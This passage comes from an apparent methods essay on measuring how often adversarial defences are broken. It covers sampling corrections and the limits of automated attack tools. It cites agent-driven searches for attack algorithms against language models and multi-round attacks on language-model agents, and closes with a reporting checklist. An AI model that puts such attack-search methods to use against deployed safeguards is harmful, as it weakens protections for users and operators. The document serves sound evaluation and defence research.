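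Researchers can correct for missing code by rewriting only a random sample of the defences that do not run. Suppose they draw 40 defences at random, only 10 have code that runs, and they break 6 of those. They then pick 10 of the other 30 at random, rewrite the code for those 10 and break 3. The estimated break rate is 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 30% = 37.5%, instead of the 60% they would get from the running code alone. Replacing each defence that does not run with the next one on the list would not remove the bias, because the final sample would contain only defences with working code.

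Tests of automated tools can also be limited to models that are convenient to use. *Auto-ART* presents a framework of more than 50 attacks, but its experiments cover only ten models, all from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard. That leaderboard's entry rules exclude randomised models, so the good results reported for the tool are not evidence that it works on randomised models.

Agents may also be weaker against defence mechanisms that nobody has attacked before. In *Claudini* (2026), agents repeatedly rewrote and tested attack algorithms against language models, using a fixed amount of computation. Their algorithms outperformed more than 30 existing ones, and *Claudini* proposes such searches as a minimum standard for evaluating defences. But most of the progress came from combining and tuning earlier methods, and agents without a library of those methods did much worse. A defence with an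 unfamiliar mechanism could therefore survive because agents have little earlier work to use.

Nasr and colleagues report that experts still routinely succeed against language models where existing automated attacks fail, although simple algorithms find adversarial examples for image classifiers far better than any person could. A study that relies on automated attacks could have experts attack a random sample of the defences that survived, to estimate how many breaks the automated attacks missed.

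Finally, even when attacks are easy to run, researchers still have to decide how much effort is enough. *Adaptive Adversaries* tested language-model agents in 21 scenarios. Attacks succeeded in at most 1% of cases when only the attacker's first message counted, but in 8.3% to 19.0% when the attacker had 15 rounds. Combining three attacker models found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best single model. An automated study could therefore test every defence and still report a break rate that depends mainly on how much effort went into the attacks.

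### What a study should report

Cinà and colleagues warn that mismatched models, unverified attack code and unequal computing budgets can bias robustness tests. Readers can judge these problems, and the effects of selection, if a study reports:

- The scope: which population of defences the break rate describes, over what dates, and whether it counts papers, ideas or implementations.
- The selection rule: how the researchers chose defences from that population, when they fixed the rule, and any later changes. For a stratified sample, this includes the size of each group and how they sorted the defences.
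- The exclusions: how many eligible defences they left out at each step and why, with a list of names.
- The criterion: what counts as broken, along with each defence's threat model, clean accuracy, claimed robust accuracy and lowest measured robust accuracy, so that readers can apply a different criterion.
- The effort per defence: the attacks, code versions and settings, the computing and expert time, the failed attempts, and the result of any check on the attack's strength.
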